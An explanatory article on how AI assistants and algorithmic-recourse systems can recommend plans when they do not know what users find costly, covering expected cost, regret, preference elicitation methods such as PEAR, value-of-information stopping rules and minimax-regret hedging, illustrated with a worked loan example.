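# How AI assistants should propose plans when they do not know what users find costly

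## The problem of recommending a plan whose cost only the user knows

AI assistants and other advice systems recommend how to get out of debt, which treatment to try, or what to change before reapplying for a job. A good recommendation depends partly on how the world works, and the system may have good information about that. It also depends on how much effort, time, money and risk each step would involve for the particular person taking it, and the system usually lacks that information. Researchers have proposed several ways for an assistant to deal with this, but they have not settled on one.

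In an example from *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022), a bank's scoring model refuses someone a loan. An automated adviser works out from the applicant's profile that lower monthly expenses would get the loan approved, so it recommends spending less. That is sensible advice for the average customer, but this applicant has recently fallen seriously ill, and the expenses are medical bills. The paper uses the example to motivate a method that asks users about their costs, and points out that nobody could infer the illness from the profile alone. The adviser was right that lower expenses would have secured the loan, but wrong about how hard it would be for the applicant to lower them.

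To give advice that respects a person's circumstances, the lender would need to collect data about their health, their family and their plans to go back to school, perhaps by mining social media. That intrusion takes away some of the autonomy the advice was meant to restore, which *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) calls an autonomy paradox. People do tell lawyers private facts without feeling less free, but a lawyer has a duty to act in the client's interest and a lender generally has none.

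### Costs, hard limits and regret

A *cost function* is a rule giving how burdensome each action is to a particular user, counting effort, time, money and risk. De Toni and colleagues write it as $C(a, s \mid w)$, where $a$ is an action, $s$ is the person's present situation and $w$ is a set of weights standing for what that person finds hard. The cost of a whole plan $I$ is the sum over its steps,

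$$C(I \mid w) = \sum_i C(a_i, s_i \mid w),$$

with each step priced in the situation that the earlier steps have produced. Order can therefore matter. Asking for a raise may be easier after finishing a degree than before.

Some actions are impossible rather than costly, and these are *hard limits*. *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users with Uncertain Cost Functions* (Yadav, Hase and Bansal, 2021) gives every possible change a cost between 0 and 1 and every impossible change an infinite cost. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) instead first identifies the actions open to the individual user, then applies a cost function to those.

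Even a few limits on what people can change can leave many of them without a workable plan. Budde and colleagues ran a search over simulated loan applicants, modelled on German credit records, who could change up to four things: income, savings, loan duration and loan amount. When every applicant could change all four, the search found a realistic plan that won approval for 96% of them. With three open it found one for 80%, with two for 54%, and with only one for 22%. A random draw decided which changes each applicant could make, so we can infer little about real borrowers from the percentages. But if applicants could make only two of the changes and an adviser wrongly assumed they could make all four, about four in ten applicants would receive a plan when no workable one existed.

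An assistant that is unsure about the user has several plausible cost functions in hand rather than one. Each of these is a *cost profile*, and if profile $k$ has probability $p_k$ and cost function $C_k$, the *expected cost* of a plan is the weighted average

$$\mathbb{E}[C(I)] = \sum_k p_k\, C_k(I).$$

*Regret* is how much worse the recommended plan is for the user than the best available plan. If $w^*$ denotes the user's true weights, the regret of recommending plan $I$ is $C(I \mid w^*) - \min_J C(J \mid w^*)$, where $J$ ranges over all the plans that would work. Even a gruelling plan has zero regret if every alternative is worse. The assistant doesn't know $w^*$, so it cannot calculate regret directly, but it can work out what the regret would be under each profile.

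### Algorithmic recourse

The field that ran into this problem early, and in a very pure form, is *algorithmic recourse*: advice on what a person could change to reverse an unfavourable automated decision. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) breaks the task into two questions that a refused applicant might put to the bank, namely why the loan was refused and what would get it approved in future. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned the second into an optimisation problem:

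$$\min_a \ \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x + a) = +1, \quad a \in A(x).$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's data, $f$ is the bank's model, $+1$ means approval and $A(x)$ is the set of changes the applicant could make. Solving the problem repeatedly, each time ruling out the combinations of features already used, produces a list of alternatives, such as going from five credit cards to three or cutting a debt from $3,250 to $1,000.

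This formula minimises cost, so any recourse system has to include some assumption about it. A music service can infer a listener's preferences from what they play. Recourse systems have no such history because, as De Toni and colleagues note, people face decisions like a loan application at most a handful of times in their lives. The work also responded to US law, which requires creditors to send refused applicants a notice of the principal reasons. These notices often give people nothing they can act on, so Ustun and colleagues proposed attaching a list of changes the applicant could make.

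*Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) reports that its authors know of no public dataset of real recourse, and that recourse for bank loans, the example used here, does not seem to exist outside the literature. The closest equivalent they found is the standard reason code on a US credit notice, such as "too many bankcards with high balance compared to credit limit", which does not specify how many is too many. The evidence from this field therefore comes from simulated applicants and from people imagining that they were refused a loan. Such evidence is good enough to test whether an idea about cost is coherent, but less suited to estimating how often the idea fails in practice.

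### Why the usual stand-ins for effort fail

Recourse researchers didn't know anyone's cost function, so they mostly used quantities they could compute from the data. They counted the features a plan changes, measured how far it moves the applicant from their starting point, or applied one cost function to everybody.

The size of a plan can be measured by the number of features it changes or by how far it moves the applicant's data. Distance needs a common scale, and a typical version is $\sum_i |x'_i - x_i| / M_i$, where $x'$ is the applicant's data after the change and $M_i$ is the range of feature $i$. Both measures remain standard. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 recourse methods on both and describes straight-line distance as capturing the overall cost of the recommended changes. But its results show that the two measures can rank methods differently.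 On one credit dataset with a simple linear model, the method whose plans stayed closest to the applicant changed nearly eight features on average, while another method changed exactly one feature and moved the applicant more than twice as far. The data can't settle which of these methods, if either, recommends the low-effort plans.

The common scale is also arbitrary from the applicant's point of view. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose records equate a year on the job with $5,000 of extra income, and a competitor whose records equate it with $10,000. The lenders would give the same person different advice, and neither figure is based on how that person would trade money against time.

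Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Recourse* that the nearest approved profile shows people what they need to reach but not which actions would get them there. Suppose an applicant would qualify with $5,000 more income or with six more months in the same job. Barocas and colleagues observe that if the raise takes six months of punishing work, the applicant might as well stay in the same job and wait. If the applicant needs the money now and has a better-paid job on offer, income looks like the right thing to change, but moving jobs resets the length of employment and may lead to a rejection anyway. An applicant who is changing jobs for the health insurance won't stay just because a lender's formula rewards staying.

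*Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024) tested whether people nonetheless prefer small changes. The study recruited 362 people in Japan who were interested in a car loan, had them submit real details about their work and education, and told them all that their application had failed. Each participant then rated five suggested plans. One was among those with the fewest changes, one was among those with the smallest total change, and three were random. How acceptable people found a plan did not correlate with either measure. Their stated willingness to act was highest for the very smallest plans and did not vary with size among the rest. The scenario was hypothetical, so the study can't show whether people would follow through. But it tests the assumption more directly than a simulation could, and its results suggest that, except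 for very small plans, knowing a plan's size is almost no help in predicting whether a user will want it.

De Toni and colleagues found something similar with simulated users, though the evidence is weaker. In one of their comparisons, a rival method produced shorter plans than theirs (about 2.5 changes against 2.8), but those plans had slightly higher true costs for the users. The difference in cost was small compared with the variation between runs.

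That leaves the single cost function for everyone, which is at least an attempt at cost rather than a substitute for it. Ustun and colleagues measure changes in percentiles of the population, so that moving up five places in a hundred costs the same whether the feature is income or savings. They say openly that this default treats every feature as equally hard to change, and they suggest that an expert could adjust it. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020) describes a way of doing so. Experts look at pairs of features and say which is harder to change, and a standard statistical model of paired comparisons turns their answers into one cost $\beta_i$ per feature, by assuming that the probability of judging feature $i$ harder than feature $j$ is

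$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}.$$

The paper's example is that any customer would find it much harder to raise their income than to change their number of bank accounts. That seems right, and a shared cost function does no harm for comparisons like it. But people differ on other comparisons, such as whether it is harder to raise income or cut spending. An expert who ranks spending cuts as easier will be right about most applicants and badly wrong about the one with medical bills. Asking more experts won't help, because their answers converge on the typical customer. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (October 2026) finds that many methods still use a fixed definition of cost that ignores the user's context and never updates on feedback.

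*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) describes a case similar to the medical one. An applicant is told to earn $10,000 more but can't take extra shifts because of childcare, and might easily have put some purchases on a debit card instead. The paper also reports an experiment in which participants played career counsellors, choosing courses for students whose internship applications had failed. Some saw a specific set of changes that would have led to acceptance, while others saw only a list of the factors that had counted most. The participants also had the course timetable, which the algorithm lacked. When the timetable clashed with the prescribed courses, students whose counsellors had seen the prescription were accepted later than the others, although about as many were eventually accepted. Most counsellors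 who saw a prescription reported concentrating on getting the student accepted rather than on doing it quickly. The task is artificial, but it suggests that people don't reliably correct for what the adviser left out, even when they have the missing information.

### A worked example

Suppose the adviser stops using stand-ins for cost and reasons about cost directly. It assigns a probability of 0.40 to the refused applicant being short of time, 0.35 to their being on a tight budget and 0.25 to their being averse to risk. Any of four plans would get the loan approved: working overtime, cutting spending, refinancing existing debt at a variable rate, or doing a little of each. The costs below are illustrative, on a scale where 10 is very burdensome.

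| Plan | Short of time (0.40) | Tight budget (0.35) | Averse to risk (0.25) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtime | 9 | 2 | 3 | 3.60 + 0.70 + 0.75 = 5.05 |
| Spending cuts | 2 | 9 | 4 | 0.80 + 3.15 + 1.00 = 4.95 |
| Refinancing at a variable rate | 3 | 3 | 10 | 1.20 + 1.05 + 2.50 = 4.75 |
| A little of each | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.00 + 1.75 + 1.25 = 5.00 |

An adviser that must name one plan and wants the lowest expected cost should recommend refinancing, because three applicants in four don't mind it much. The remaining quarter, who worry a great deal about interest rates, face the highest cost in the table. Their regret is 7, because refinancing has a cost of 10 for them and overtime only 3. The other two groups each have a regret of 1. Refinancing is also no group's first choice. People short of time would rather cut spending, and everyone else would rather work overtime.

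Refinancing is also only narrowly the best guess. If the share of risk-averse applicants rises from 25% to 28%, and the other groups shrink in proportion, spending cuts become the best guess, with an expected cost of about 4.91 against 4.96 for refinancing. The one-third of applicants on a tight budget then bear the cost of 9. A small error in the adviser's estimate of the group shares therefore barely changes the average cost, but it changes which applicants are hurt.

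Counting changes would not have helped here. The three single-step plans would have tied, and the plan that does a little of each would have ranked last, even though it is the only one that no group finds worse than 5.

The table leaves out hard limits. The applicant with the medical bills cannot cut spending, so the 9 under spending cuts should be infinite for them. But a single infinite entry with nonzero probability makes a plan's expected cost infinite, so an adviser that used this calculation would never suggest spending cuts to anyone. This is a good reason to handle impossibility separately from cost.

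The adviser has four alternatives to simply recommending refinancing. It could first ask the applicant a question or two, then recommend whatever plan fits the answers. It could hedge with one plan, such as a little of each, that is tolerable for every kind of applicant it has in mind. It could offer a small menu of different plans and let the applicant pick. Yadav and colleagues take this approach, scoring a set of plans by the average cost of its lowest-cost member. Or it could propose refinancing as a first draft and wait for the applicant to object.

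Choosing among these depends on facts that aren't in the table. Asking is useful only if people can describe what they find costly accurately enough to distinguish one profile from another. Questions also take time and patience, and they may change the judgement they are meant to record. When the assistant guesses instead, some users lose out, and it matters whether they are a random quarter of users or the same people every time. An assistant that asks only when the answer would change its advice must be able to tell beforehand whether it would.

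## The case for asking before proposing

The most direct way to find out what a user finds costly is to ask. Supporters of asking first argue that some costs leave no trace in the data an assistant holds, as with the refused applicant's medical bills, so better inference won't reveal them. They also argue that answering a question takes much less effort than following a bad plan. An applicant can answer in seconds, but one who follows the wrong advice may work months of overtime before learning that another plan would have been easier.

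Neither claim would matter much if a good adviser could guess clients' preferences. Doctors and financial advisers usually meet their clients and know far more about them than goes into a bank's scoring model, so their record shows how well guessing works under favorable conditions.

### How well human advisers guess

Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012) argue in *Patients' Preferences Matter* that choosing a treatment requires both a medical diagnosis and a *preference diagnosis*, which is the doctor's inference of what the patient would choose if fully informed. Doctors get hardly any training in preference diagnosis, despite training for years in medical diagnosis.

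Mulley and colleagues compare two women who had breast surgery they did not need. Linda, aged 58, did not have cancer. The hospital had mixed up her biopsy results, and it investigated at once. Susan, aged 78 and with heart failure, did have cancer. After her mastectomy she spoke to a friend of the same age who had chosen hormone therapy instead, because she thought she would probably die of something else first. Susan would have done the same if she had known the options. Nobody investigated her case, because nobody else knew that anything had gone wrong. Mulley and colleagues call this a silent misdiagnosis. Any adviser that guesses what users want can make the same kind of mistake without finding out, because users who quietly struggle with a bad plan, or drop it, don't make the complaints that would teach the adviser to do better.

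Their shorter article, *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), gives figures for how large the errors can be. Doctors believed that 71% of patients with breast cancer would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. Doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy would give top priority to living as long as possible, but the actual figure was 59%. The article also cites a British randomised trial of treatment for abnormal menstrual bleeding, in which 38% of women had surgery after receiving a decision aid and an interview about their preferences, compared with 48% of the others. These women received both, so the figures don't isolate the effect of being asked.

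The breast cancer figures are guesses about patients in general, and a doctor could be wrong about the average patient but still judge their own patient correctly. *Mind the gap*, a study of men with localised prostate cancer, tested this more directly by asking urologists to estimate how much weight their patients gave to different considerations. The urologists did poorly. They were not significantly better than people with no medical training who had never met the patients and knew only their ages. The study was small, so it could have missed a modest advantage for the urologists, but it should have detected a large one.

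An adviser may also fail to imagine a whole type of person. *Is There Any Difference in Preferences Between Patients and Physicians?* sorted patients and physicians into types by what drove their choices among diabetes drugs. The largest type of patient, at 31%, cared a great deal about out-of-pocket cost and rather little about the drug's effectiveness or side effects. No type of physician had similar priorities. A physician who relied on their own priorities would therefore misjudge nearly a third of patients, especially on cost. Such differences seem to be common. *Quantified patient preferences for lifestyle intervention programs for diabetes prevention* reports that systematic reviews have found them in most studies comparing patients' and physicians' preferences.

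*Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) used a much larger sample, drawn from Canadian firms' records on more than 10,000 advisers and 800,000 clients. The clients' recorded traits, including age, income, wealth and stated tolerance for risk, explained only 13% of the variation in the share of their portfolios held in equities. Adding the adviser's identity raised that to 32%. Many advisers also invested through their own firm, and for these the adviser's own portfolio was by far the best predictor of what the clients held. Among clients who switched adviser during the period, the adviser's identity still mattered after the researchers controlled for every lasting difference between clients, which suggests that the pattern is not only due to cautious clients choosing cautious advisers.

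These advisers did ask first, collecting a "Know Your Client" form from each person with questions about risk tolerance, investment horizon and financial knowledge. The answers had some effect, since the most risk-tolerant clients held about 80% of their portfolios in risky assets and the least tolerant about 40%. But the advisers used the answers much less than one would expect.

*Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024) is somewhat more favourable to advisers. The researchers showed invented investor profiles to 424 independent German advisers and 450 members of the public, none of whom stood to earn a commission, and asked how much each investor should put into risky assets. The advisers adjusted their advice to the profiles more than the lay people did, and broadly as portfolio theory recommends. Professionals can evidently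 use information about a client when they are given it, although their own risk aversion and income still influenced their advice.

The medical evidence more directly supports asking than the financial evidence does. The Canadian records add the condition that a questionnaire helps the client only to the extent that the answers change the plan.

### What a question is worth

Decision theory builds that condition into its definition of the *value of information*, which is the expected improvement in the final recommendation from getting an answer, before the cost of asking is subtracted. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, take the idea from Raiffa and Schlaifer's work of 1961 and apply it to assistants built on language models. They write it in terms of benefit to the user. In terms of cost, the value of a question $q$ is

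$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \min_I \sum_k p_k\, C_k(I) \;-\; \sum_y P(y)\, \min_I \sum_k p_{k \mid y}\, C_k(I).$$

The first term is the expected cost of the best plan the adviser could recommend now. In the second, $y$ runs over the possible answers, $P(y)$ is the probability of each, and $p_{k \mid y}$ is the probability of cost profile $k$ after answer $y$. The adviser picks the best plan for each answer, and the formula averages the resulting costs. A free question can't have negative value, because the adviser could always ignore the answer and recommend the plan it would have chosen without asking.

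In the loan example, the best plan without asking was refinancing, at an expected cost of 4.75. Suppose the adviser first asks, "Are you short of time?" Four applicants in ten say yes, and for them it recommends spending cuts, at a cost of 2. The other six say no. Of these, 58% are on a tight budget and 42% are averse to risk, and overtime is the best plan for both groups, with an average cost of about 2.42. The expected cost after asking is therefore

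$$0.40 \times 2 + 0.60 \times 2.42 \approx 2.25,$$

and the question is worth 4.75 − 2.25 = 2.50. The same calculation works for the other obvious questions.

| Question | Plan if yes | Plan if no | Expected cost after asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are you short of time? | Spending cuts | Overtime | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| Is your budget tight? | Overtime | Spending cuts | 2.50 | 2.25 |
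| Are you averse to financial risk? | Overtime | Refinancing | 3.00 | 1.75 |

The adviser should ask about time if the question burdens the applicant by less than 2.5 on the same scale. For someone short of time, the entire plan of cutting spending is a burden of only 2, so a single yes-or-no question would have to be more of a burden than that whole plan to fail the test. If one answer in ten is wrong, the value of asking drops to 1.95.

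Asking about time also rules out refinancing, which was the best guess only because most people could tolerate it. Once the adviser knows a little about the applicant, it no longer needs a plan that most people would tolerate. This is why supporters of asking say that a good question can replace many bad guesses.

However, the calculation covers only the profiles the adviser has thought of. If the applicant with medical bills is also short of time, they will truthfully say yes and be told to cut their spending, which they cannot do. The diabetes study suggests that the profiles an adviser misses may be common.

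### PEAR: learning costs from choices between plans

With three profiles and four plans, an adviser can work out every question by hand, but a realistic case has many possible actions and a continuous range of costs for each. De Toni and colleagues also doubt that people can put numbers on those costs. Their system, PEAR (for "Preference Elicitation for Algorithmic Recourse"), asks users to choose between complete plans and infers the costs from their choices.

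PEAR begins with a prior, a probability distribution over weights for how hard each kind of change is for the user. It searches for plans that would get the loan approved and puts two to four of them into a *choice query*, which asks the user to pick the one they prefer. Which plan is easiest depends on the user's weights, so PEAR looks for the set whose easiest plan has the lowest expected difficulty across the possible weights. This is also a sensible way to build a menu of plans to offer. Finding the best set would take too long, so PEAR adds plans one at a time, each time choosing the one that improves the set most.

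For the loan applicant, the best pair of options is overtime and spending cuts. People short of time should choose spending cuts, and everyone else overtime. The choice therefore separates applicants in the same way as the question about time, without anyone having to describe their circumstances.

PEAR doesn't treat the choice as certain proof, because people sometimes pick the plan that is slightly worse for them. In its more realistic version, the probability that a user with weights $w$ picks plan $I$ from the set $O$ is

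$$P(I \mid O, w) = \frac{e^{-\lambda C(I \mid w)}}{\sum_{J \in O} e^{-\lambda C(J \mid w)}},$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means more consistent choices. When two plans cost a user nearly the same, the choice between them is close to a coin toss. When the costs are far apart, the user almost always picks the cheaper plan.

The system then applies Bayes' rule, raising the probability of weights that would have made the user's choice likely. If the applicant picks spending cuts and $\lambda$ is 1, the probability that they are short of time rises from 40% to about 86%. Most of the remainder goes to the risk-averse profile, because a risk-averse person would find spending cuts only slightly worse than overtime (4 against 3) and would still pick them about a quarter of the time. The probability of the tight-budget profile falls almost to zero, because someone on a tight budget would find spending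 cuts much worse than overtime (9 against 2).

PEAR next treats the user as having taken one step of the plan they just picked, so that later queries can capture how each step changes the cost of the next. It then searches again with the updated weights and builds a new query. After a set number of rounds, PEAR averages over the updated weights and searches for a final plan. It can also stop as soon as the user is happy with a plan it offers.

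De Toni and colleagues report that "after only a handful of queries", their method, PEAR, produces plans that cost users up to 50% less than plans from methods that ignore their preferences. The main comparison used ten queries. When users chose imperfectly, PEAR's average plan cost 49% less on a dataset of census records, and 38% less on a dataset of credit records, than plans from the search method it builds on, which uses no queries. For the quarter of people whom the scoring model rated furthest from approval, the reductions were 31% and 18%. It is a little disappointing that asking reduced costs by a smaller percentage for these people, since they need the longest plans, but PEAR did find workable plans for more of them (99% against 71% on the census data, and 58% against 47% on the credit data).

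How much ten queries reduce regret depends heavily on how people answer. The researchers measured regret on a scale where 1 is the regret of a plan made with no queries and 0 is that of a plan made with full knowledge of the user's weights. On the credit data, users who chose perfectly from sets of four ended at about 0.15. Users who chose imperfectly from pairs ended at about 0.45, so nearly half of the initial regret remained.

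The researchers simulated all of these users. They drew each user's weights from the same family of distributions that PEAR uses as its prior, and had the users choose according to the formulas that PEAR uses to interpret choices. PEAR did cope with one kind of error. When the researchers deleted all its information about how one action affects the cost of another, average costs rose by about 18% on the census data and 6% on the credit data. The experiments make a good case that PEAR can recover costs from choices when people have stable costs and choose roughly as assumed, but they can't show that real people meet those conditions. De Toni and colleagues note that a test with real users would be hard to arrange because it would have to stage a situation in which someone feels unfairly treated by a machine's decision about their own life.

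### Asking about limits before making any plan

Budde and colleagues object to methods that show users plans first and collect reactions afterwards, because a choice between two plans is of little use to a person who can carry out neither. They propose asking before the system makes any plan. In the simplest version, users sort the changes a plan might include into those they can make and those they can't. They can also rank the changes they can make by difficulty, or give each a difficulty score. The system rules out the changes users can't make and turns the ranks or scores into weights in the cost function.

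As shown above, the hard limits sharply reduced the share of simulated loan applicants with a realistic plan. Those figures came from an exhaustive search that rejected every unrealistic plan. Budde and colleagues also tried a trained system that finds plans much faster and treats realism as a goal rather than a requirement. With two features open, it still found a plan that would win approval for 99% of applicants. But only 48% got a plausible plan, meaning one that leads to a profile at least as likely in the data as the applicant's current profile, compared with 89% when all four features were open. With one feature open, 84% got a plan that would win approval and 26% got a plausible one. The average cost of the plans that worked rose only moderately in the exhaustive search, from 0.057 with four features open to 0.078 with two, while costs varied between applicants by more than that average.

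Asking applicants what they can't do makes a recourse system appear to perform worse, because it rules out some of the plans the system could have proposed. But the applicants couldn't have carried out those plans, so this shouldn't count against asking.

Rankings rule nothing out, so the exhaustive search found plans for as many applicants with them as without them. They reduced the share of cases in which it recommended the applicant's hardest change from 61% to between 39% and 49%, depending on how steeply the weights rose with difficulty. In the trained system, that share fell from 85% to between 3% and 4%, but plausibility also fell, from 89% to between 53% and 63%. Difficulty scores had a similar effect, reducing the share from 83% to around 20%. Measured cost rose by roughly a quarter in the exhaustive search, but the researchers weighted every feature equally when measuring it, so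 the increase means that the plans involved larger changes, not that applicants would have found them harder.

Those percentages also show why a ranking can't replace the question about limits. A ranking looks the same whether the change at the bottom of a person's list is unpleasant or impossible. If that change is impossible, an exhaustive search guided only by rankings would still give about four in ten applicants a plan they can't use. The applicant with medical bills needs a way to say that spending cuts are out of the question.

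Budde and colleagues then looked at the effect of limits that differ between social groups. They used the gender recorded in the loan data and added an invented race attribute that had no effect on anything else in an applicant's record. Every applicant could change only two features. Applicants with a "privileged" profile were more likely to be able to change their income and savings, while those with a "non-privileged" profile were more likely to be able to change the size and length of the loan. In one scenario, 90% of white applicants and 5% of non-white applicants had the privileged profile.

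Women's plans were already more costly and less plausible than men's when the system assumed that everyone could change everything. The gap widened when the system took limits into account, even with profiles assigned at random, and widened further when the researchers gave the privileged profile to the top quarter of earners. When they tied limits to race, a racial gap also appeared, and non-white women fared worst. The researchers built these differences into the simulation, so the result doesn't show how large such gaps are among real borrowers. It does show that an audit could find equal treatment by race only because the lender never asked what people were able to do, though asking would reveal the gap, not close it.

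All of these experiments used randomly sampled preferences. The researchers also assume that people will report their limits truthfully, reasoning reasonably that a false answer only gets them a plan that doesn't fit. They acknowledge that people might be less truthful if a public body offered extra help to those with more limits.

### Knowing when to stop

One objection to asking first is that it would exhaust users. Someone with ten possible actions could face 45 pairwise comparisons, plus questions about how much of each action they could manage. If asking first meant learning exactly how burdensome a user finds every action, few people would put up with it for a loan application, and even fewer for a dinner recommendation.

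Supporters reply that the assistant only needs to know enough about the user's cost function to choose a plan. Dong and colleagues subtract a penalty $c$ from each question's value of information, which gives a net value of $\mathrm{VoI}(q) - c$. At each turn, the assistant asks the question with the highest net value. Once no question has a positive net value, it recommends the best plan it has.

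In the loan example, the adviser should stop after one question. Once the applicant says they are not short of time, the adviser is only 58% sure that they are on a tight budget, but overtime is the best plan for both remaining profiles, so a second question would not change the plan. An adviser who had to be 90% sure of the applicant's profile would ask it anyway. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) makes the same criticism of methods that pick the most informative question, because often only a small part of what one could learn about a person affects the decision.

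Besides asking fewer questions, an assistant can ask easier ones. In recommender systems, comparing two items in full may mean going through dozens of attributes, so Vendrov and colleagues suggest asking people to compare partial descriptions that mention only a few. An adviser could ask whether the applicant would rather work five extra hours a week or spend $200 less a month, without describing the rest of either plan.

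Dong and colleagues tested their stopping rule with two language models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending a flight and shopping online. The models estimated how likely each possible user intention was, predicted how the user would answer each candidate question, and used the rule to decide whether to ask. The rule matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives separately for each condition. When the number of questions was fixed in advance, asking more improved results up to a point, then worsened them as the penalties for asking added up. The stopping rule also led the models to ask more when the stakes were higher. When a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal, with the same penalty per question, the models kept asking about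 the disease for several rounds after a rule based on their confidence had stopped.

The rule did worse when the penalty for asking was higher. In the combined animal and disease task with Gemini, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10 it scored 1.38, and a tuned confidence rule scored 2.28. At 0.20 the best policy was to ask nothing, which scored 0, and the rule scored −0.96. With accurate probabilities, the rule shouldn't do worse on average than asking nothing, because it calls for a question only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. The most likely explanation is that the model overestimated how much it would learn. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals. The researchers also chose the penalty and applied it equally to every question, whereas a real assistant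 would have to estimate how much its user minds being asked.

Looking only one question ahead can also make an assistant stop too soon. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a question with little value of its own may be worth asking because the answer makes a later question useful. Suppose the adviser considers asking whether anything in the applicant's life has changed in the past year. Neither answer alone would change its recommendation, so the question has no value under the one-step rule and the adviser never asks it. But if the applicant said yes, the adviser would ask what had changed and learn about the illness. PEAR also looks only one question ahead. De Toni and colleagues and Vendrov and colleagues both accept this shortcut because planning a whole sequence of questions is generally too hard to compute.

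## The case for one plan that suits many kinds of user

An adviser can't always learn what it needs to know by asking. Some users have no patience for questions, and some would rather not tell a lender about their health. Others will answer carelessly or without really knowing. The case for hedging is that an adviser with so little information should choose a plan that won't go badly for any kind of user it might be dealing with.

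### Minimax regret

The standard formal version of hedging is *minimax regret*, the rule of choosing the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. The rule dates from the work of Leonard Savage in the 1950s. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, apply it to software that makes recommendations without fully knowing what the user wants. In terms of cost, they start from the most that any user could lose by getting plan $I$ instead of plan $J$:

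$$R(I, J) = \max_k \,[\,C_k(I) - C_k(J)\,],$$

where $k$ runs over the cost profiles the adviser considers possible. The maximum regret of $I$ is the largest of these losses over all the alternatives, $MR(I) = \max_J R(I, J)$, and the adviser recommends the plan with the lowest $MR$. The probabilities of the profiles don't come into it.

In the loan example, the lowest cost of any plan is 2 for applicants who are short of time, 2 for those on a tight budget and 3 for those averse to risk. A plan's regret for each group is its cost to that group minus the group's lowest cost.

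| Plan | Short of time | Tight budget | Averse to risk | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtime | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Spending cuts | 0 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Refinancing at a variable rate | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| A little of each | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The mixed plan is the minimax-regret choice because it leaves nobody with a regret above 3, while every specialised plan leaves some group with a regret of 7.

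A simpler rule is to pick the plan with the lowest worst-case cost. This also selects the mixed plan here, but the two rules can give different results. Suppose the adviser adds a profile for an applicant who finds every plan very hard, at a cost of 9. Overtime, spending cuts and the mixed plan now all have a worst-case cost of 9, so the simpler rule produces a tie. Minimax regret still selects the mixed plan, because every plan is equally hard for the new applicant, who therefore has no regret under any of them. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from a task about blending candy. The planner's records had the wrong prices for two ingredients. Both true prices reduced the achievable profit, but only one changed the best blend. Not knowing the other did no harm, because no blend could have avoided that loss.

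Boutilier and colleagues leave probabilities out because it is hard to estimate how common each set of preferences is among a wide range of users, and much easier to put limits on what those preferences could be. In the loan example, a small error in the shares can change the best guess but not the maximum regrets. They add that a recommendation that is good on average is "cold comfort" to someone for whom it turned out badly. They report that this has caused friction with companies that use such software for purchasing, because the companies want a guaranteed limit on how much money they could be missing out on.

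### When users give up

So far the example has assumed that applicants carry out whatever plan they get. Suppose instead that they abandon any plan that costs them more than 6. Everyone finishes the mixed plan. Risk-averse applicants abandon refinancing, so 75% finish it. Those on a tight budget abandon spending cuts, which leaves 65%, and those short of time abandon overtime, which leaves 60%. Refinancing had the lowest expected cost, but a quarter of the people who receive that plan never get their loan.

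Whether this makes the mixed plan better depends on what the loan is worth and how soon people give up. Suppose the loan is worth $V$ to every applicant, on the same scale as the costs. If those who give up do so immediately and lose nothing, refinancing is worth $0.75V - 2.25$ on average and the mixed plan is worth $V - 5$, which is better only when $V$ is above 11. If they keep trying until they have borne a cost of 6, refinancing is worth $0.75V - 3.75$ on average, and the mixed plan is better when $V$ is above 5. Hedging is therefore most useful when people discover only after months of trying that they can't bear a plan.

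The limit of 6 is an assumption. Any limit from 5 to just under 9 gives the same completion rates, but if applicants abandoned every plan costing more than 4, nobody would finish the mixed plan, while the other three would keep their completion rates. Hedging makes users' experiences more alike, so they may all abandon a plan that is slightly too costly.

### Combining hedging with questions

An adviser that can ask a few questions can combine asking with hedging. If a plan has a maximum regret of zero, it is the best plan for every profile, and no answer could improve on it. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, built a test for language models around this condition. In one example, a group is choosing an apartment, and one comparison in its preferences is missing. If the same apartment is best either way, the assistant should pick it without asking. Across 4,320 tasks,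 the models were much better at recognizing when they needed to do more before acting than when they could act immediately. Of GPT-6 Astra's 321 failed decisions, 303 were on tasks where it already had enough information to act. Some of this gap may be due to the instructions, because on a separate set of paired tasks, the share of pairs that Astra got right rose from 77% to 98% when Li and colleagues spelled out what an answer should contain.

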